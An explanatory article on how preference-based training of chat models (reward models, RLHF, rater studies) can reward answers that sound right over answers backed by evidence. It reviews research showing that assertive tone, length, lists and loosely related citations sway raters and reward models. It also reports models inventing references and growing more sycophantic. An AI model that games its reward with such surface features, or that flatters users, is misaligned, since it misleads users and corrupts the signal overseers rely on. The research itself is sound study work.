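# The "plausibility complex" in large language models: how training can favour answers that sound right over answers that rest on evidence

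## What plausibility, evidence and honesty mean, and how chat models are trained

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that a company has trained further to answer questions. In part of this further training, a person, or sometimes another model, compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. This works well when the judge can tell which answer is right. A judge who can't tell must still pick, with little to go on except surface features such as fluent sentences, a confident tone, an orderly structure or apparent sources. Training can then reward answers for sounding right when it should reward them for resting on evidence.

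"Plausibility complex" is a label for this pattern, not an established technical term, and no research paper seems to define it. The closest named concept is "epistemia", which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) introduced in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. It describes a condition in which plausible language replaces checking, so that readers feel they know something without having judged it. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) uses a related phrase, "plausibility artefacts", for the errors of a system that has mastered the form of language without verifying what the words refer to. The plausibility complex is narrower than either idea because it concerns what the training signal rewards, rather than language models and their readers in general.

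In an invented example, a user asks a chat model how large the market for compostable fishing nets will be in 2030. In answer A, the model replies that no reliable estimate exists and cites two published ranges that conflict, one ending at $80 million and the other starting at $200 million. In answer B, it gives a figure of $412 million, a growth rate of 11.8% a year and a tidy list of drivers (regulation, consumer demand, cheaper materials), but cites no source. A rater, the person or model that judges which answer is better, must choose between them without access to market data.

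### An old complaint about machines that talk

The suspicion that conversational programs merely sound plausible is much older than chat models. Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA, a program at MIT that held typed conversations by searching each sentence for a keyword and rearranging the user's words according to a rule. It could answer "I am BLAH" with "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH meant. *How ELIZA’s Success Revealed the Pitfalls of Machine Credibility* quotes Weizenbaum's warning that ELIZA showed how easily a machine creates an "illusion of understanding, hence perhaps of judgment deserving of credibility".

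The complaint returned in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, wrote that it "has no idea what it's talking about". In Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), the philosopher Raphaël Millière used Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who care about the truth enough to hide it, and bullshitters, who care only about persuading. Millière granted that GPT-3 doesn't intend to deceive or convince anyone, but argued that, like the bullshitter, it lacks any intrinsic concern for truth or falsity.

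After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the remark became common. An essay from the following weeks, *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, described language models as "trained to produce plausible text, not true statements". A Financial Times column, which ran in The Irish Times as *Why chatbots are bound to spout bulls**t* (2023), has the wording people remember: "What ChatGPT deals in is not truth; it is plausibility." The column's main example came from the economist David Smerdon, who had asked ChatGPT for the most cited economics paper of all time. ChatGPT named "A Theory of Economic History" by Douglass North and Robert Thomas, which it said was published in 1969 and cited more than 30,000 times, but no such paper exists. Smerdon guessed that ChatGPT produced the title because heavily cited economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles and "history" is a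 likely next word, and that it chose the names because North is a heavily cited economic historian who did write a book with Thomas.

The remark is less informative about preference-based training, meaning training on comparisons of answers, than one might expect. The GPT-3 of 2020 was a text predictor trained without raters' comparisons. Critics already found it plausible and unreliable, so the problem did not begin with preference-based training, though such training may add to it.

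Taken literally, the remark is also too strong. *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator* reported that a language model did far better than chance when researchers asked it to judge its own proposed answers, so a model that learns to sound convincing also learns some ability to tell true from false. The essay also set aside tasks where the problem matters little: debugging, where the user can test the answer; fiction, where truth is irrelevant; and translation, where parallel texts in the training data act as a source of truth. Quattrociocchi and colleagues still defend the strong version. They argue that true and false continuations are drawn from the same probability distribution, that nothing inside the model separates them, and that greater scale sharpens "likelihood, not validity". That is a fair description of the objective of pure text prediction, but a poor one of current training as a whole,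 a good part of which gives a reward only when a program has confirmed that the answer is correct.

In the post that launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" as a limitation. One reason it gave was that reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, had no source of truth to draw on. This was the most useful early statement of the problem because it identified a difficulty in a specific training step, which can be examined.

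### Five properties that come apart

Plausibility is how likely an answer seems to a reader who has not checked it. It depends on the reader, so a figure that looks sensible to a student may look absurd to someone who works in the trade. Researchers also use the word in related senses. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls a model's explanation of its own answer plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding". A separate property, faithfulness, is whether the explanation matches how the model really reached the answer. *PRobELM* (2024) is a benchmark, or standard test, of how well models themselves pick out likely scenarios. Across ten models, skill at this did not directly track factual accuracy.

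An answer is true if it matches how things are. The invented economics paper was plausible but false. A true answer can also sound implausible. If a wine glass falls onto a trampoline and bounces, most people who don't know about the trampoline will doubt the true report that it bounced.

Evidential support is the degree to which identifiable sources, data or tests back an answer. A model that correctly guesses a town's population gives a true answer without support, while a false answer can have good support if it rests on two careful surveys that share an undetected flaw. Citation support is narrower and means that a source backs the specific claim it is cited for. If a figure appears nowhere in the cited report, the claim lacks citation support, even if the report is real and reputable.

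A model is honest when its claims, and the confidence it expresses in them, match what it internally represents as true. A model that learned a common misconception from its training text and repeats it is honest but wrong. If a model internally represents a claim as false but agrees with it because the user seems to want that, its answer is dishonest even if the claim happens to be true.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its statements turn out to be right. If it says it is "80% sure" of a hundred statements and eighty are right, it is calibrated at that level of confidence. A confident tone doesn't show that a model is calibrated, and OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth* warns users that "Confidence isn't reliability". Hedges, words that mark a statement as uncertain, help only if they appear where the errors are.

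Calibration and honesty are easy to confuse, but a model can have one without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a model that forecasts a 30% chance of rain every evening will be perfectly calibrated over the year. If its internal state clearly points to a storm one evening, the same forecast is dishonest because it misreports what the model represents as true. An overconfident model that faithfully reports its confidence is honest but badly calibrated.

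In the fishing-net example, answer B is plausible but has no evidence behind it, and nobody can know before 2030 whether it is true. Its honesty depends on whether the model represents $412 million as a finding or merely as a number that fits the sentence, and the reader cannot see this. Answer A's claim that published estimates conflict is supported if the two ranges really are in the sources it cites.

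### When the most plausible answer is not the one marked correct

Palta, Balepur and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, measured one gap of this kind. They took 250 questions, half from a benchmark about social situations and half from one about general common sense, and paired each question with each of its answer choices. Five people rated each pair from 1 ("impossible") to 5 ("very likely"), giving 5,000 ratings. No rater saw more than one answer to the same question.

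In 22.4% of the questions from each benchmark, the answer with the highest average rating was not the one the benchmark marks as correct. One question describes Ash, who has redeemed themselves by retaking a failed test, and asks how Ash will feel. Raters gave "proud" 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but the benchmark marks an answer other than "proud" as correct.

This is evidence that the answer people find most plausible can differ from the one marked correct, but it does not show that people prefer falsehoods a fifth of the time. The "correct" answers in the social benchmark are a majority vote among five people. When Palta and colleagues inspected the mismatched questions, they mostly found ambiguous wording or answers that did not fit the question. When they showed people all the options at once, the majority choice matched the benchmark in over 87% of cases. Models did worse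 than people on the mismatched questions. On the social ones, GPT-4 agreed with the benchmark 53.8% of the time and people 71.2%, compared with 89.9% and 94.4% on the other social questions. The safest conclusion is that even on everyday questions that need no expertise, an answer's plausibility is an imperfect guide to whether it is marked correct, and the result depends on how people are asked.

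### From text prediction to a chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). The result, a base model, continues text and does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook by a researcher who has built open chat models, gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the fact, and their answers differed mostly in form.

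Everything after pretraining is called post-training. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still predicts tokens, but on example conversations, and learns only from the answers. About 10,000 examples were enough for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became the standard. In the ChatGPT post, OpenAI described a weakness of this stage. The ideal answer depends on what the model knows, but the example reflects what its human writer knew. A model can therefore learn to state things as confidently as the writer did, even when it lacks the writer's knowledge.

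The next step is to collect comparisons of the model's answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI took conversations between its trainers and the model, picked a message the model had written, generated several alternatives and had the trainers rank them.

People can't rank answers fast enough to guide millions of training steps, so developers use their rankings to train a reward model, which predicts raters' judgements. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. A reward model scores the answer as a whole, so the score doesn't show how much an invented figure and the well-organised paragraph around it each contributed.

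Reinforcement learning then puts the reward model to work. The policy (the chat model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers) writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. To keep the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of reward, developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting model. In the usual notation the policy maximises

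E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the two distributions differ, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. The whole sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some developers skip the separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the pairs, a method named direct preference optimisation, but the judgements that drive the training are of the same kind.

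### How a choice becomes a number

The standard reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength p, and that a rater picks B over A with probability p(B) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model scores answer B one point above answer A. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, the formula predicts that 1 / 1.37, or about 73%, of raters will choose B. A gap of zero predicts an even split, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions.

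Training the reward model lowers the quantity −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs. This quantity is small when the model scores the chosen answer well above the rejected one, and large when it scores the rejected answer higher. In this formula, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the first answer over the second. The formula has no term for whether either answer is true. If 73 raters in 100 choose answer B, the gap is about 1, whether they chose it because they looked up the market and found that B was right or because B has an exact figure and a neat list.

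A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as length or tone, that can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure.

### How much training still runs on preferences

Chat models now go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as well as RLHF. In this method, a program replaces the reward model and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, however well written. For example, if the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the program checks whether the final answer is 77. If the task is to write code, the program runs tests on the code.

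The balance between preference training and training on checkable problems has shifted quickly. Lambert reports that Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 checkable prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, used checkable problems for its main reinforcement learning run and added general preference reward models in the last stage. Its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the GPU hours used to pretrain the underlying model. By 2026, a single experiment on how to scale reinforcement learning could use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning for each, then merge their skills into one model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten.

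Nobody outside the leading companies can give an exact figure for the split, because the makers of models such as ChatGPT and Claude do not publish their full recipes. Judging from the open ones, checkable tasks account for most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Training still uses preferences too, and Lambert writes that reasoning models "still utilize large amounts of RLHF". Which tasks each method covers probably matters more here than the percentages. Programs can check mathematics, code and some precise instructions. Lambert's example of the other kind of task is a request to explain opportunity cost, where scoring means judging clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness all at once, and no test returns a definite result. The fishing-net question is also of this kind, because no program can check a figure for 2030 in 2026. If training scores the figure at all, the score has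 to come from a rater or from a model of a rater.

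## How people rate answers they cannot check

A rater can read both answers about compostable fishing nets in under a minute, but checking them takes much longer. Answer A cites two published estimates, so the rater has to find both and confirm the ranges. Answer B cites nothing, so the rater has to look for market reports, get past paywalls, and work out whether each report counts nets alone or all biodegradable fishing gear. After an afternoon of this, the rater might know whether $412 million is in line with other forecasts, but not whether it is right. A rater who is paid a fixed fee per comparison also earns less per hour by checking.

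Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, expected raters to take shortcuts, relying more on qualities they can see on reading, such as fluency, than on those that take work to check, such as factual accuracy. The agreement among their own raters fits this expectation. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request, which is easy to see, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

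People also differ in their checking habits, so effort is only part of the explanation. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Some always checked and others never did. A warm manner also made people more likely to agree with the chatbot's incorrect answers. Raters may differ in the same way, so preference data probably mixes checked and unchecked choices.

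### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues studied what goes into a single quality score. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of them, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten types of error: harmful content, bad grammar, claims to abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusal, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request, and self-contradiction. A different group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then fitted a Lasso regression, which predicts the quality score from the errors and sets the weights of uninformative errors to zero. Each remaining weight is the expected drop in the quality score when that error is present.

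Six of the ten error types kept a weight in the regression. The other four each occurred in fewer than 1% of texts, so the regression gave little information about their effect. Raters penalised refusing a reasonable request most heavily, and penalised factual errors and inconsistency much less. The same tendency may lower Answer A's rating, because it declines to give a figure for 2030.

The regression probably understates the problem. Its error labels also came from crowdworkers, so it omits any error that both groups missed.

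As a control in the same experiment, the researchers paired some texts with requests that the model had not been answering. Raters correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Changing the request did not make the texts less accurate, and the instructions told raters to judge accuracy in absolute terms. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters first decide whether an answer is good or bad overall and then find errors to match.

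The researchers next varied the tone with a hidden instruction to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". When the model Command 52B was asked how to make sloe gin, its cautious answer began with a statement that it didn't know much about the subject, and described ordinary gin instead. Its assertive answer opened with "Sure!" and gave a recipe that starts by boiling half a cup of sloes with sugar and water. With no instruction about tone, the same model gave a recipe that involves pricking 500 grams of sloes and putting them in a jar. Both recipes read smoothly, and a rater who has never made sloe gin has no obvious way to choose between them.

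Because a change of tone can also change the content, the researchers annotated 300 examples themselves for each error type to estimate the true error rates. They excluded refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% to 24% of answers. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more of them in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, whereas the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

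The researchers concede that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. But being stricter than the crowdworkers would not by itself explain why the two groups ranked the two kinds of answer differently. Complicated language did not have a comparable effect. The crowdworkers estimated about as many factual errors in the more complex answers as in the simpler ones, although the researchers found fewer in the more complex answers.

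Across all the answers, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. These correlations do not show whether a firm tone led to higher scores or whether good answers strike people as firm. Comparing the versions written under hidden instructions gives slight support to the first explanation, since assertive versions scored slightly higher than ordinary ones and cautious versions scored lowest. But telling a model to write as if it were unfamiliar with a topic may also make its answers less useful.

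Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same level of quality, raters judged Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, to be more assertive than Command 52B. The researchers called this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality, but the two models differ in many other ways. All of these models are now far out of date. The findings about raters are probably less dated than the findings about models, because people's reaction to a confident tone does not change with each new release.

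### Arguments that add no evidence

An argument can also make an answer seem more plausible without adding new evidence. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions from the group's 2024 study and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. They had GPT-4o write one argument for each answer and one against it. Five new raters judged each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both, giving 3,000 ratings on the same 1-to-5 scale. The baseline was the 2024 ratings, which people had made without seeing arguments.

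One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the benchmark's answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o argued for this answer by saying that a bedroom is private and quiet, and against it by saying that people in many households share the room. Neither argument contains any information about this particular person, only a circumstance that would matter if it were true.

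Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the social questions and 0.45 on the general ones. Arguments against lowered the ratings of correct answers by 1.39 and 1.08 points. Surprisingly, arguments in favour also lowered the ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 and 0.44 points. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers start to doubt that something is obvious when someone argues that it is plausible.

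These shifts narrow the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. Without arguments, people rated correct answers about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones on the social questions and 1.9 on the general ones. When every answer came with an argument in its favour, the gap fell to just over 1 point on both. Someone comparing two chat answers is in a similar position, since each usually comes with its own supporting reasons.

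Some of this movement may be reasonable, because raters can notice a possibility they had overlooked when they read a good argument. For arguments in favour on the social questions, the change in the distribution of ratings also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069), though the other five comparisons passed it. But these were common-sense questions, so every rater could check the arguments against a lifetime of experience. Few raters have any experience of the market for compostable nets, so a fluent argument for the $412 million figure would probably persuade them more easily.

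Palta and colleagues also gave 17 language models the same rating task. Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' average ratings of them by 0.82 to 1.03 points, about twice as much as they raised people's. Replacing human raters with the models of early 2025 would therefore not have removed this weakness.

### Wrong advice and the option to say "I don't know"

A person who cannot check an answer can sometimes decline to judge. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still decline when a chatbot offers an answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer.

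The researchers chose questions about details that people rarely write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. Stronger models often answered correctly, but GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The experiments therefore measure what people do when AI advice is wrong, not how often it is wrong.

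In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult the model declined 6%. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers prepared in advance and found a larger gap, 44% against 3%. The next experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence and gave half of the participants a financial incentive. They gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

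| Condition | Questions declined | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

With no money at stake, people who had access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it and more than twice as confident. Money helped somewhat: people asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions instead of 5.44 and gave more correct answers, but they hardly declined more often. When the researchers repeated the experiment and reminded people of the payments before every question, the share of questions declined rose from 2% to 8% among those with AI and from 32% to 41% among those without it.

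In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in search summaries. With no money at stake, people who saw the advice declined to answer 1% of the questions, while people who didn't see it declined 35%. An answer can therefore affect people who did not seek it out.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the effect cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But participants may have had no reason to suspect this, since someone used to correct answers from chatbots would not expect six wrong ones in a row. The experiments compared advice with no advice, not polished advice with clumsy advice, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from fluency. They do show that people can replace an honest "I don't know" with a wrong answer they cannot check, and that they then feel surer than before.

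Paying raters for accuracy is also of limited use for preference-based training. Hosking and colleagues proposed trained and incentivised raters as a partial remedy, and these experiments suggest that payment does make people more careful. But the experimenters could pay for accuracy only because they knew the colour of the uniform, and there is no answer key for the fishing-net question.

Conversational style also seems to affect trust. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who found that the more conversational a chatbot was, the more people set aside their usual belief that machines lack human intuition, and the more likely they were to trust it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Ways to verify the information may restore some scepticism.

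General warnings look less promising. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 508 people a chatbot's information about nanoparticles in sunscreen and tested a disclaimer about its uncertain training data. The disclaimer did not significantly affect how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. Their existing attitudes mattered most. This may be because a warning about the whole answer doesn't help people identify which sentences to doubt.

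### Citations as a cue

Citations tell readers where to check an answer, but they also make it look well supported to readers who never open the source. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected data that can help separate these two effects. On the study's public website, a user typed a question, two anonymous models with web search answered it, and the user could vote for the better answer. Over seven weeks in spring 2025, the site collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes from people in 136 countries. About a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact, and the rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations and explanations.

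The researchers started from the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies standard reward models, and added terms for differences between the two answers, such as length and number of citations. The coefficients for citations (0.209) and length (0.334) were both positive, meaning that answers with more citations and longer answers won more often. For about 800 conversations, a language model also split each answer into claims, read the web page cited for each claim, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

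On average, irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much extra preference for an answer as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. In the Bradley–Terry formula, either value means that a one-unit advantage on the study's normalised scale raises an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

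Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many loosely related citations may have other merits users like, and a vote does not record whether the user opened a link. The votes also partly reflect taste. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Still, the result is what we would expect if many users notice that a citation is present and few read the source.

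Scientists behaved differently in a similar experiment. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built *SciArena*, a website for questions about the research literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterise. In its first phase they recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour of training. The site has collected 20,832 votes. The table compares the coefficients from SciArena with those from Search Arena.

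| Feature of the answer | Search Arena, general users | SciArena, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

The researchers gave higher ratings to answers whose citations supported them than to answers whose citations didn't, and paid little attention to the number of citations. The comparison is not exact, however. Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category, so contradictions may account for part of the negative coefficient. They also removed bold text and bullet points from the answers, leaving less formatting that could sway the ratings. Both models in each pair worked from the same 30 retrieved passages, so the answers differed mainly in how they used the sources.

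### What expertise and access to sources explain

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) examined expert votes more closely in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. Most of their data, 12,249 comparisons, came from SciArena, so their results are more a reanalysis of those votes than independent confirmation. They added 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, a dataset in which 31 annotators with doctoral-level training judged answers to scientific questions.

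Their main addition was to measure the diversity of citations separately from the number. They used Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer with ten citations, nine of them to the same paper, has a diversity of 0.47, while an answer that cites five papers once each has a diversity of 2.32.

In the SciArena votes, an increase of one standard deviation in the difference in source diversity between two answers raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. The effects were larger in ResearchQA, where diversity raised the chance by 11.7 points and the number of citations lowered it by 6.5. Zhao and colleagues found a small positive coefficient for citation count in largely the same votes as the SciArena analysis. The two results seem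 to conflict, probably because Hou and colleagues held diversity constant, and when two answers have equally diverse sources, the one with more citations is probably more repetitive.

Access to the sources cannot explain the whole difference between experts and general users, because the experts in both datasets could consult the cited papers and users of Search Arena could presumably follow the links too. Expertise makes checking easier. A chemist who works on RNA may recognise from an author and a year that a paper is about something else, while a general user has to open the page and read it. Training, motivation and the kind of question also differed between the two websites. None of these studies gave the same answers to experts and non-experts, so the role of expertise is plausible, but they did not measure it.

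Experts use surface features as well. In ResearchQA, length had the strongest effect. An increase of one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 21.4 points. Longer answers may have been more complete, but length is also the easiest feature to see. The same experts marked answers down by 10.1 points when the numbered citations didn't match the reference list. That penalty is sensible, but a reader can find the mismatch without opening any of the papers. When three of SciArena's developers reviewed 133 votes from the wider scientific community, they judged 9% to be wrong and another 17% debatable.

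### When the judge is a model without the sources

Developers often use language models as raters because expert votes are slow and expensive to collect. Zhao and colleagues tested how well models predict the researchers' choices on 2,000 SciArena comparisons. The best model, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the researchers 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate check, a second expert from a closely related field agreed with the first 82% of the time. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

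Hou and colleagues gave the same comparisons to four openly available models: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Skywork, which was trained specifically as a judge. The models saw the question and the two answers, but not the cited papers. All four preferred diverse citations more strongly than people did in the SciArena votes, with effects between 5.2 and 7.5 points. Skywork penalised answers with more citations by 12.8 points, while Gemma and Qwen showed no significant preference about the number. In ResearchQA, none of the four showed the experts' strong dislike of mismatched references, and all except Skywork favoured longer answers.

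The researchers then damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, but not its text. They moved the publication years into the future, replaced them with wrong past years, scrambled the words in the titles, or swapped the web addresses so that each title pointed to a different source. The first three changes made all four judges less likely to choose the damaged answer, by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Swapping the addresses made them less likely to choose it by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was significant for just two of the judges.

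The swapped addresses are the most relevant case because they leave a list that looks normal but sends the reader to the wrong sources. Human readers would discover this as soon as they clicked. A model judge that cannot open the pages has to rely on appearance or memory. It also reacted inconsistently to appearance, since wrong past years lowered its preference more than future years did, although no published paper can date from the future. Hou and colleagues recommend the obvious remedy of letting model judges open the cited documents.

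### Invented references and real sources that do not fit

A citation may name a source that does not exist, like the economics paper that ChatGPT attributed to North and Thomas. It may also name a real source that does not support the claim, as when a model cites a report on all biodegradable fishing gear for a figure about nets. A reader can usually catch an invented source with a single search, but to catch a misused one, they have to find the source, read the relevant part and compare it with the claim.

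Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague selected 50 widely cited behaviours of language models that researchers had described between late 2022 and late 2025, and repeated the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. According to Губайловский's Russian news report of November 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, almost half of the behaviours had practically disappeared, on average about 16 months after their first description. Invented references had become very rare in the newest models, but three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with the user.

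In another 2026 test, described in AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026), researchers asked chatbots for ten scientific references at a time and did not get one fully accurate list in 25 attempts. The median completeness score was 40%. The report appeared in May, before the latest models in the Stanford study, and the test used a stricter standard than that study. A wrong author or a broken link was enough to make a list count as inaccurate, so a chatbot could fail without inventing anything. The results can be reconciled with the Stanford study's if newer models name real papers but still make mistakes about them.

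Fewer fabrications should make answers more reliable overall, but they also change which errors remain for raters to find. Miroyan and colleagues examined the irrelevant citations in the Search Arena data and found that some models had cited sources on neighbouring topics, some had made up a connection between source and claim, and some had presented their own inference as if the source contained it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary use: people easily catch obvious fabrications but miss the errors in plausible citations and mostly correct summaries.

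Suppose answer B cited a real trade report for its $412 million figure. A careful rater could confirm in seconds that the report exists and comes from a reputable publisher, and might reasonably stop there. The rater would have to open the report and find the right table to learn that the figure covers ropes, traps and lines as well as nets.

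## What reward models learn from those ratings

A reward model learns only which answer won each comparison, but it must also score answers that no rater saw. Each pair shifts the model's parameters slightly in favour of the chosen answer, in proportion to 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is how far the model's predicted probability of that answer winning fell short of 1. This factor is 0.05 if the model gave the chosen answer a 95% chance of winning, and 0.73 if it gave it a 27% chance. All answers share the same parameters, so a step that raises the score of one bulleted answer tends to raise the scores of other bulleted answers too. Over many comparisons, the model learns to give higher scores to answers that have whatever features the winning answers shared.

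A reward model can learn to favour a feature that no rater cares about. Suppose raters care only about accuracy and pick the more accurate answer 80% of the time. Each pair contains one list and one piece of prose, and the list is more accurate in 70% of pairs, perhaps because careful writers like lists. Lists then win 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons. A reward model that can't detect accuracy predicts these choices best by giving every list a bonus of ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49 points. More comparisons of the same kind would make the estimate of the bonus more precise but wouldn't remove it. The bonus would disappear if the model could detect accuracy perfectly. Real reward models detect it imperfectly, so we should expect surface features to count most on questions where the model is worst at telling right from wrong, such as how large a market will be in 2030.

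### From a slight tilt to a firm preference

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for such patterns in Skywork, a public collection of preference data used to train many of the best open reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model with no other information about the answers would add 0.64 points for a list and 0.18 for jargon.

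The researchers then tested four reward models trained on this collection. For each of five features (length, lists, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness), they prepared 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions carried any traces of rewriting. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became a claim that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Three people judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. A reward model "prefers" the answer it scores higher.

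The reward models disagreed with people about lists in only about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too, but they disagreed about jargon and vagueness in more than half. Averaged over the five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choice.

Part of this gap comes from how the test counts. A bonus of 0.18 points for jargon predicts that 54% of raters will pick the answer with jargon, but if two answers differ in nothing else, the reward model scores that answer higher every time. The bonus is small, but a policy can gain it on every answer it writes. The counting doesn't explain why people disliked the jargon in the rewritten pairs when the original raters had slightly favoured it. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that features in the original data were mixed with other qualities. Experts use technical terms,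 for instance, so the original raters may have favoured jargon because of the expertise that came with it.

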